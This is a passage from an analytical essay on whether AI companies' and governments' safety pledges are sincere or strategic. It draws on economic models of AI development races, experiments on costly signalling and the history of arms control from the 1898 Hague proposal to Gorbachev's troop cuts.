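A safety rule can also cost the leader more than its rival. The leader's models may be more capable and need more tests, and legislators can exempt small companies or apply the strictest duties only above a threshold, as some AI laws do. If the rule adds 12 to the leader's unit cost and 3 to the rival's, the leader's profit falls to 529 and the rival's rises to 484, which gives the smaller rival, rather than the leader, a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

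Stigler recognised that small firms often benefit from politics, where they have more influence than their sales would give them in an unregulated market. When the United States restricted oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. An outsider therefore can't tell from company size alone who would gain from a safety rule. They also need to know what compliance would cost each company, which depends partly on how much of the required work it already does.

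### Pledges that avert a law

Pre-emption instead profits the firm by keeping a rule from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which is costly for them. Finally, the firms compete as in the Cournot example.

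Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers, but they would have to spend 4 campaigning for it. Their net gain would be 6, so a pledge worth slightly more than that is enough to stop them from campaigning. If a campaign would cost more than 10, the firms need not pledge anything. If it would cost only 1, they would have to offer more than 9 and might prefer to fight the law. Pledges should therefore be most common when campaigning is moderately expensive, and weaker the more it costs. Each firm would also prefer that the others make the pledges, so an industry that can coordinate will avert more laws than one that can't.

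Maxwell and colleagues concluded that pre-emption can leave both firms and consumers better off. Firms have to offer consumers enough to make a campaign not worthwhile, and everyone saves the cost of lobbying. This holds if neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. It also requires voluntary measures to be binding, for instance because firms have built them into their factories. If Halden could abandon its testing promise after the licensing bill had died, the public might end up with neither the tests nor the law, and would have to pay for a new campaign. The firms in the model are identical, so none can use a pledge to burden another.

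Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release the American government did not regulate. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and they were lower, relative to industrial output, in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the theory that firms respond to the threat of regulation. But companies had to start disclosing their releases in 1987, and there are no earlier data for measuring the effect of disclosure.

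The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* are more direct evidence that a pledge can weaken demand for a law. In them, modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, so companies have a reason to prefer a joint pledge to separate ones.

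### Races between AI developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two teams racing to dominate a market with AI. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs money and slows it down, or unsafely, which is free and faster. The winner takes a large prize, but a team that has worked unsafely may have a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams copy strategies that have done well.

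If unsafe work is 50% faster, the teams do best overall by working unsafely when the chance of disaster is below a third. When that chance is above 78%, self-interest is enough to make them careful. Between these levels, both teams would be better off if they were both careful, but each is tempted to work unsafely.

Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle range but can discourage useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Han and colleagues found that a voluntary system did better. Teams could promise to work safely or openly decline, and only teams that broke a promise faced a penalty, which slowed their development. In the middle range, the most successful teams worked safely only if the other team had also promised to, and punished it if it cheated. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams broke their promises.

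These results depend on a disaster hurting only the team that causes it. If it also hurt bystanders, the public would want safe work even at lower levels of risk, and a team that openly declined to commit would be more of a problem. The model also gives both teams the same costs and assumes that every breach becomes known, so it can't represent a pledge that burdens a rival more than the team making it, or one that a team breaks in secret.

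Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) analyzes two identical frontier AI developers that each decide when to release a model. More work before release makes the model better and safer, but the first to release gets more than half the market. Economists call this a preemption game because each firm tries to move before the other. In Qi's numerical example, the first developer to release gets 70% of the market. Both release at time 0.38, although a developer with no competitor would wait until 2.40 and the best time for society is 2.64.

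Promises to wait make no difference if breaking them has no consequences. If each developer can see the other break its promise and punish it, both can wait until time 2.40 to release. Qi's equations imply that each would then earn about 0.36 instead of 0.15, on a scale where the whole market for a perfect model, released immediately, is worth 1. Both developers gain because neither has to rush, so a company can profit from a safety commitment without hurting its rival.

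A legal minimum quality standard could delay release until the best time for society. A compulsory waiting period could backfire if developers had to stop improving a model once they announced it, because they would announce it too soon. Qi also found that additional competitors make developers release earlier, which gives established companies a public-spirited argument against newcomers. The faster of two developers would reach a minimum standard first and could take the larger share of the market without rushing.

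The weakest assumption in Qi's model is that better AI is always safer. More capable AI might be more dangerous, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by separating capability from safety. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

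Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and restraint, meaning keeping pace with safety research, would halve this growth. Both firms would prefer restraint if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. Each might still race if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh found that low risk leads to racing and high risk to restraint, while at intermediate levels either can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

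In the restrained equilibrium, a leading firm may pause while its rival catches up, which is the opposite of what a firm would do to burden a competitor. The model gives a selfish reason for restraint that Stigler's theory lacks. But it leaves out laws and differences in compliance costs, so it can't show whether a company asking for a binding slowdown fears a disaster or a competitor.

### Rules for developers and for those who build on their models

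A rule can also shift costs between a developer and its own customers, which is why Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard for specialists alone can backfire. In their simplest example, a developer and one specialist share revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a rule makes the specialist responsible for ensuring the finished product reaches 0.4. The developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist has to make up the difference, and total safety falls to 0.4. By the model's equations, the developer's payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.388, while the specialist's falls from 0.375 to 0.228.

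A stronger rule for both can prevent this. If the developer had to reach 0.5 by itself and the finished product had to reach 1, safety would double and each company's payoff would rise to 0.438. Each would like the other to invest more but can't rely on a promise, so the law makes their agreement enforceable. A developer that asks legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves might therefore be trying to pass costs to its customers. It might also reasonably believe that the risks differ between uses.

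The example has only one developer and one specialist, and both obey the standard. Competition may change the results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares audits of a model's provider with rules for the firms that use the model. Moderate audits are always beneficial if the firms already invest in safety. If the firms invest nothing, audits help when the market is not too competitive or the provider has little bargaining power.

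### Five tests for a pledge

The models of signalling and competition suggest five questions to ask about any safety pledge.

1. What does the pledger pay, and when? Money already spent on tests that the company would not otherwise have run is the best evidence. A company that only asks for a rule pays nothing for compliance until the rule takes effect, and a conditional commitment may never cost it anything.

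2. Would an insincere party find it dearer? A high price is not enough, because a sincere company may find the pledge even more expensive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer races because it believes that its rivals are less careful. Such a developer would think slowing down was dangerous as well as costly. It might refuse a pledge that an opportunist with a comfortable lead would happily make.

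3. Can outsiders see a breach? Rivals, customers and regulators can only punish what they can detect. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but not how far it has got with models that it uses only internally.

4. Can the pledger rewrite it alone? A company that can change its promise whenever it likes never has to break it. Some freedom to revise is sensible while the science of AI safety is young, so it matters whether anyone else has to approve a change and whether the company must announce it before acting on it.

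5. Does it cost rivals more than the pledger? In the two-firm example, the rival's unit cost had to rise by more than twice the leader's before the leader gained. Meeting this condition shows only that a supporter could profit. A proposal that fails it can reveal more. A leader that backed a rule adding 12 to both firms' unit costs would give up 224 in profit, so it would need some other reason, such as concern about safety, a wish for legitimacy or fear of a stricter law.

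## Experiments on how people judge costly and cheap promises

In the signalling models, observers notice how costly a pledge is to its maker and draw the right conclusion from it. Political scientists and economists have tested whether people do this by showing them threats, concessions and promises with different costs and recording how much they believed each one. The experiments below involved territorial disputes, a nuclear deal and laboratory games rather than AI pledges, so they apply to AI companies only by analogy.

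### Threats at three prices

In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Participants first read that countries' true intentions are sometimes difficult to know. They then read that Country X had a territorial dispute with Country Z and had threatened war if Z did not withdraw. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly). In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had already incurred the cost and could not recover it whether or not it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings, each from roughly 140 people.

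| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a free threat, the highest sunk cost raised the average by 0.85 points and the highest tied-hands cost by 0.46. The increase for installment costs was only 0.35, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the cost had no effect. Quek writes in the abstract that every mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak, because even the advantage of a cost of 10 over a cost of 2 was only marginally significant. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, which is discouraging for pledges such as promising to fund an auditor every year.

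For three of the four mechanisms, a low cost was no better than none. On average it did slightly worse, though these differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. Quek's participants knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could see that X had chosen a low cost. If people judge safety pledges the same way, a company that spends a little on testing may gain no credibility from it when everyone knows it could afford to spend far more.

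Even a cost of 2 made the threat more believable when the cost was reducible, but most of this apparent advantage over other types of cost comes from a low rating at a cost of 0. In this experiment, X recovered the whole cost if it carried out the threat and lost it otherwise. Its payoffs were therefore the same as in the tied-hands version, in which X paid nothing if it carried out the threat and the full cost if it didn't. Ratings for the two versions were almost the same at costs of 2 and 10. At a cost of 0, when X had nothing to pay or recover in either version, the rating was 1.34 points lower in the reducible-cost version, and the most likely explanation is the wording.

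This gap between two descriptions of the same free threat is larger than the effect of the highest cost in three of the four experiments. That should worry anyone who hopes to measure how much credibility a company gains from a given expense, since how the company words its announcement could matter more than the expense.

Quek left out the countries' names, histories and military strength to isolate the effect of cost. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated and extended a range of survey experiments to test the effects of such simplification. They found no evidence that it mattered much whether a situation was hypothetical, but adding contextual detail weakened the effects they measured. People judging a company's real pledge are also influenced by news reports and their existing opinions of the company, so the pledge's cost may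 affect them less than cost did in Quek's survey.

### Games with real senders

Laboratory games can show whether costly signals are accurate, because one participant sends a signal to another and the experimenter knows each sender's type. A survey about Country X can't show this, because X is fictional and will never carry out or abandon its threat.

In 2016 Quek published two experiments of this type, one online and one with participants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Players had money at stake, and Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning a stronger incentive to fight. Senders could pay 2 to send a costly signal, which in theory only resolved senders should have been willing to do. Resolved senders did pay more often, but receivers were just as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. When the threat had cost nothing, 51% of receivers online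 and 56% in the laboratory backed down.

This result fits the theory poorly. In the earlier example, customers who saw Halden's $4 million pledge became certain that the company was sincere, but Quek's receivers had a similar clue and mostly failed to use it. One reason may be that the cost was too small, since a cost of 2 did not impress people in the 2017 survey either. A pledge may have to cost much more to convince an audience than to deter an opportunist.

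People can also make the opposite mistake. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted promises that took more effort more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not think these promises were more likely to be honest. Perhaps they wanted to reward the effort. A ministry might similarly favour a company that had worked hard on its safety policy without believing the company was more likely to follow it.

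Free promises can be more informative than standard models allow. In *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros compared free and costly messages in a game with cooperative and uncooperative players. Uncooperative players had an incentive to copy what cooperative players would say, but about half did not, even when messages were free, apparently because they were reluctant to make a promise they would break.

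Cost had two opposing effects in this game. Given the same messages, cooperative players were more willing to cooperate if the messages had been costly. But they also sent fewer messages when they had to pay. The second effect was larger, so free communication produced more mutual cooperation and left the cooperative players better off. Cooperative players who didn't pay to send a message resemble the sincere companies in the Halden example that could not afford to pledge. A regulator who ignored every cheap promise would lose some information.

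Companies may not share the players' reluctance to lie. Someone who breaks a promise minutes after making it may feel guilty, but an executive who signs a pledge may leave the company before keeping it becomes inconvenient, and the successor may feel no personal obligation. The finding that half of uncooperative players would not lie is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many companies mean what they promise.

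### Legislators and the public

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) surveyed decision-makers from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, as well as members of the public. This addressed a common objection to such experiments, that students and online volunteers do not run foreign policy. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved leaders and the public thought a country was.

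The leaders still disagreed considerably about how credible the signals were. Their general outlook on foreign policy helped explain this, but their military and political experience did not. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues therefore argue that theorists should stop treating the audience for a signal as uniform. In the Halden example, every customer began with the same 30% estimate and drew the same conclusion, which makes the arithmetic easy but leaves out this disagreement.

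People also consider more than cost. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How do Observers Assess Resolve?*, varied many features of an international dispute at once and found that ordinary citizens paid attention to a country's capabilities, stakes, past actions and signals. A group of elite decision-makers interpreted costly signals much as the American public did. Both groups thought democracies less resolved than autocracies. This is a problem for the idea that audience costs make democratic leaders' threats especially credible, which depends on foreigners expecting voters to punish a retreat.

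*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments on other topics, each tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This is some reason to think that officials would respond to a safety pledge roughly as Quek's volunteers responded to a threat.

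The survey evidence is a weaker guide to how trained intelligence analysts judge promises. A legislator answering a survey has only a short description to go on. An analyst assigned to judge whether a rival state means to honour an AI agreement might spend months comparing its statements with satellite images, intercepted messages and chip purchases. This extra evidence could make the analyst rely less on the announcement, or it could just provide more material for defending a first impression. None of these experiments can show which is more common.

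### Why distrust can cancel a signal

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, although a costly concession should matter most to people who distrust the country making it and so need reassurance. Costly signals therefore pushed opinion further apart.

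Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's general beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. A hawk who is sure that Iran is hostile can find reasons to dismiss almost any concession, such as that Iran did not need what it gave up. A dove has no wish to look for such reasons.

In terms of the signalling models, the hawk and the dove disagree about how much an insincere party would have lost by making the concession. Suppose two officials hear Halden's pledge. Beforehand, one thinks there is a 60% chance that Halden is sincere, and the other, a sceptic, thinks 20%. If both believe that every sincere company would make the pledge but only one opportunist in five would, they should raise their estimates to 88% and 56%. The sceptic moves further, and the two end up closer together. But if the sceptic believes that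 nine opportunists in ten would pledge, the sceptic's estimate rises only to 22%, and the officials end up further apart than before.

So a low opinion of Halden does not by itself cancel the signal, but it does if it leads the sceptic to assume that the pledge was cheap. Halden might then achieve more by showing that official its accounts and testing contracts than by making a more expensive pledge, although a determined enough sceptic could doubt the accounts too.

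The sceptic may also be right. If the pledge hurts a rival, many opportunists would make it, and the official who is slow to trust Halden understands the situation better than the one who isn't. A widening gap doesn't prove that anyone is biased, either. On the more favourable assumption that only one opportunist in five would pledge, an official who began at 5% should rise to 21%, a gain of 16 points, while one who began at 60% should gain 28 points, even though both are reasoning correctly. Kertzer and colleagues are rightly careful to describe their results as "consistent with motivated skepticism".

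### Groups and rival countries

Governments usually judge their rivals in meetings. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, 2025) reports a large experiment on how groups interpret costly signals. Groups initially rated an adversary as more resolved than individuals did, and they changed their minds less when they received new information. First impressions may therefore matter more in a small group than any later signal. The experiment concerned an adversary's resolve, not its honesty, but groups could well be slow to revise their judgements of honesty too.

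*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), an earlier set of three group experiments, dealt more directly with offers from an opponent. It tested several biases, including reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Giving a group a hierarchy did not significantly reduce them, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. Norvia, the hypothetical state that offers to cap its training runs, should expect a rival's cabinet to think less of the offer, even if the same text would have seemed reasonable from a neutral country.

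Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) surveyed the public in the United States and China, the two countries most often said to be in an AI race, for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma arises when each side takes steps to defend itself without realising how threatening they look to the other. Respondents in both countries showed evidence of such thinking, especially those in China. Encouraging people to adopt the other country's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. Helping the two publics understand each other's fears may therefore not lead them to trust an AI agreement.

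However, a company or state with strategic motives does not need to persuade its harshest critics. If Halden wants to stop a licensing bill, it only has to satisfy the undecided legislators. In the earlier experiments on environmental programmes, a modest voluntary measure was enough to weaken support for much stricter rules. Participants only had to think that the measure made a law less necessary, whether or not they believed the companies were sincere. Experiments can therefore help explain why an insincere pledge would be worth making, but finding out whether a particular government or company was sincere requires other evidence, such as its officials' private messages to one another.

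## Arms control archives and what governments wanted from the limits they proposed

Once a government opens its archives, historians can compare what officials promised in public with what they told one another in private. The files on arms control show that several governments proposed limits because they could not afford a new weapon or because a rival was better placed to build it. In other cases, the private papers support two opposite readings of a government's motives.

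The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three reasons for wanting an agreement. Some officials want disarmament for its own sake. Others want stability, which means limiting the weapons that tempt a country to strike first. Others want advantage, and try to restrict a rival more than their own country, which Maurer calls competitive arms control. This motive can be sincere, since an official who thinks the rival is more likely to start a war may believe that superiority keeps the peace.

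### Russia's peace conference and the price of artillery

On 24 August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference to stop the growth of armaments. The Russian circular, which appears in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, called this "the supreme duty of every modern State".

The private discussion had begun six months earlier, prompted by new field guns in France and Germany. The French gun absorbed its own recoil, so the crew did not have to aim it again after each shot. The German gun fired six rounds a minute, while Russia's existing guns fired one. *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914* (Stevenson, 2018) recounts that the war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, told the tsar that matching such weapons would cost Russia 130 million roubles and its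 rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. Kuropatkin proposed a treaty in which the two countries would put off new artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute.

Other ministers changed the plan. According to *New Light on the Peace Conference*, a 1907 report in the Wairarapa Age, the finance minister, Sergei Witte, objected that Austria was sure to refuse and that the offer would reveal Russia was short of money. He suggested asking all the powers to economise instead. Muraviev also saw that a treaty between two countries would leave both behind the others. According to Stevenson, Muraviev thought that caps on troops and budgets would be easier to monitor and might favour Russia, which already had a very large army. The foreign ministry also hoped that a reputation for peacefulness would make it easier for Russia to expand in East Asia.

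Foreign governments suspected much of this at the time. Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, describes ministers across Europe asking what Russia stood to gain, and some concluded that it wanted to avoid the cost of matching Austrian artillery. Leaders in France, Russia's ally, feared that Russia would deprive them of their new gun to save itself money, and Kuropatkin had to go to Paris to reassure them.

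At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed that no country increase its army or military budget for five years, or its naval budget for three. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, stresses that Russia wanted to halt growth without cutting existing forces. Such a freeze suits a country that expects to fall behind. Germany opposed the proposal openly, and most of the other large powers agreed with Germany in private. On arms limits, the delegates only expressed a wish that governments would study the matter, but they did agree on new laws of war and a system of arbitration.

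Without waiting for the result, Russia's war ministry had decided in the summer of 1898 to buy quick-firing guns, partly because it wrongly believed that Germany already had them. This decision makes the appeal look hypocritical, but a government short of money also has a real interest in a freeze and might well have kept to one. Best concludes that the tsar's motives were mixed. The tsar had also met Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate whose book argued that modern weapons had made war impossibly destructive.

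Russia's later behaviour is more revealing than the circular. In 1906, when it drew up the programme for a second Hague conference, it insisted that the delegates not discuss arms limits. Brzeziński (1981), in *Rosja a sprawa ograniczenia zbrojeń na konferencji haskiej w 1907 r*, gives several reasons. The tsar had lost interest after the failure of 1899, and Russia did not want to annoy Germany. Above all, Russia meant to rebuild its navy, which had just lost most of its modern warships in a war with Japan and fallen from third to seventh in the world.

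Britain took up the cause in July 1906, asking for arms reductions to go on the agenda. It had launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship more powerful than any before it, and the German parliament had voted to build similar ships. Brzeziński interprets the request as a move to preserve Britain's lead over Germany. But the British government was divided. The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, and other Liberals wanted to spend the money on social programmes and hoped Germany would follow a British example, while the Admiralty objected. Over eight years, Russia and Britain had each taken whichever position suited its fleet or its treasury, though some of the people arguing for those positions plainly believed in them.

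### Washington, 1921: an offer made in the expectation of refusal

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning larger battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop and naming the ships each should scrap.

President Warren Harding came to the naval arms talks reluctantly. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he had campaigned for a big navy, but Congress voted overwhelmingly for a resolution urging talks. Harding still told Henry Cabot Lodge, a powerful senator, that he strongly wanted to build six planned battle cruisers. Lodge did not believe for a moment that Britain or Japan would accept the American offer. If they refused, they would take the blame. A month before the conference, Harding told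 a friendly journalist off the record that if sweet talk failed, the United States would race to build ships. Congress might have paid for them if the talks had failed.

The offer was therefore partly a way to win an argument at home, and it became a real limit because the two rivals, Britain and Japan, accepted it. Both were under financial pressure. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had said he "would pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas", but the British economy shrank by almost a tenth in 1921 and newspapers were demanding cuts. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold in six years, to almost a third of all government spending, and its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that the country could not keep up.

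Katō wanted a fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one, and the Americans would allow only 60%. Meanwhile, American codebreakers were reading the delegations' messages. They deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 of them, according to the U.S. Army, and learned that Japan would settle for less than it was asking, according to a historical note by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The American negotiators therefore had the sort of evidence during the talks that historians usually get only decades later.

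In return for accepting the lower ratio, Katō asked Britain and the United States to limit the fortification of their bases in the western Pacific. Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse to fund major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Japan gained naval dominance near its own shores, and the United States gave up bases it probably would not have built. Harding's private remarks could make the American offer look like a mere manoeuvre, but the treaties still restrained battleship construction until the mid-1930s.

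### Nixon, Kissinger and the missile defence treaty

Half a century later, American officials again offered to limit weapons that Congress was unwilling to fund. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and covered nuclear missiles and the anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) meant to shoot them down. Many strategists feared ABMs because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack first.

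President Richard Nixon had promised voters that he would restore American superiority over the Soviet Union. In May 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote in a memo that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Officials disagreed about how to achieve this. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) than the Soviet Union's. They wanted to build Safeguard, a twelve-site ABM system. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency thought that ABMs were dangerous whoever had them, and wanted to ban them.

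In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. By the autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not soon pay for twelve sites. They began to support a strict limit on ABMs, to hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would let the United States build. Maurer shows that both factions then backed nearly the same proposal for opposite reasons. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to limit each side to one or two bases, and the Soviets immediately accepted the principle.

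Laird and Packard soon regretted it. A Senate debate that summer suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile fields in the Midwest. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. It later demanded thousands of interceptors for the United States while the Soviet Union kept a single base in Moscow. Soviet negotiators insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger decided that nothing else was negotiable. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two bases, later reduced to one.

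The advocates of advantage had nonetheless won several concessions. The treaty allowed some testing, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify, and placed no limit on research short of testing. It also let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Soviet delegates and American supporters of stability thought this clause unnecessary. President George W. Bush invoked it in December 2001, when he announced that the United States would leave the treaty and build missile defences.

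The companion agreement on offensive missiles did less to slow competition. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, describes it as imperfect and says it spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. This fits Maurer's (2022) argument in *Competitive arms control*, which draws on newly opened archives, that American leaders used the talks to channel nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was strong, as well as to cooperate.

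*Arms Control Among Rivals* (Maurer 2021), an earlier paper of advice to American officials, sets out three rules for doing this deliberately. The United States should avoid limiting weapons in which it has a decisive lead, insist on equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals keep an advantage in weapons it does not want to build. The rules suggest a test for outsiders, since a country that offers to limit its own area of strength breaks the first rule and may have some other motive. But Laird and Packard would have passed that test in the autumn of 1969, because they supported a strict limit on ABMs even though they thought the United States was ahead in the technology. An observer would also have needed to know that they had given up on Congress. Similarly, a company that offers to forgo a product may already have failed to raise the money for it.

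### The Baruch Plan and the question of who disarms first

Private papers have not settled what the United States wanted from the first plan to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

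Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

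On a generous reading, the United States was offering to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. The plan grew out of a report by officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They believed that inspection alone would fail and that only international ownership could prevent an arms race. Gromyko's alternative would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The previous August, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

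On a suspicious reading, the plan would have protected the American monopoly. Other countries would have had to open their mines and laboratories during a transition whose length the United States could influence, while American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. Baruch had added the demand about the veto, which Soviet leaders were very unlikely to accept. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. That month President Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

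Truman's letter is less damning than it sounds, because a president who sincerely wanted international control would also have refused to disarm before it worked. Each side asked the other to take the risk first, and each proposal suited the country that made it. If either government had proposed steps in an order that left it exposed for a time, that would have been much better evidence of sincerity than anything in the letter.

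### Germ weapons: a pledge kept and a treaty broken

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. Officials who had reviewed the programme that year advised that the weapons were unpredictable on the battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore lost little militarily by renouncing the weapons, and it reduced a danger to itself.

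The Soviet Union and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It banned developing or possessing these weapons but provided for no inspectors. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a greatly expanded weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after its scientists had begun to defect.

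Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, recalled that Soviet specialists did not believe Nixon and assumed that the American programme continued in secret. His account may be partly an excuse, but it fits the signalling models. The United States could have made the same announcement while continuing the programme, and Soviet intelligence had no reliable way to confirm that every laboratory had stopped.

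The legally binding treaty failed and the unilateral announcement held, although a treaty normally looks more serious and the next president could have reversed the announcement. The United States had decided that it did not want the weapons, but the Soviet Union had not, and without inspections the treaty made little difference to what either country did. The published text and the list of signatories did not show any of this.

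### Gorbachev's test ban and Gorbachev's tanks

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. Western governments had learned to distrust such gestures, and the Reagan administration called this one propaganda. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so a pause was convenient, and it could resume testing whenever it liked.

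The moratorium lasted longer than the sceptics had expected. Gorbachev extended it several times while the United States went on testing, and he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after eighteen months. The pause must have hampered its weapons designers, but outsiders could not tell by how much. If the designers had needed few tests in that period, even a hostile government could have paused testing without losing much.

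In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever other countries did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe. This persuaded many more people. Western military planners had worried for decades about a sudden attack by those divisions, and a government planning one was unlikely to withdraw them. Western governments could also watch the tanks leave, and bringing them back would have taken time and been obvious, whereas a nuclear test site can reopen with much less warning.

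Gorbachev had selfish reasons too. Notes from Politburo meetings show he was convinced that military spending was crippling the economy and that domestic reform could not succeed without cuts. Maurer mentions that some observers think Gorbachev made dramatic concessions from a weak political position to gain support at home. Financial need arguably made the tsar's proposed freeze of 1898 a less credible signal of peaceful intent, but it did not have that effect on Gorbachev's concessions. The freeze would have left Russia as strong as before relative to its neighbours, whereas Gorbachev gave up forces that a hostile Soviet Union would have wanted, as the theory of costly reassurance requires.

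Nobody can isolate the effect of the speech, because by the end of 1988 the Soviet Union had also accepted inspectors on its territory and begun to withdraw from Afghanistan. Each step made the next more believable. Some officials remained unconvinced, and the new administration of President George H. W. Bush spent its first months in 1989 reviewing whether to trust Gorbachev.

### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

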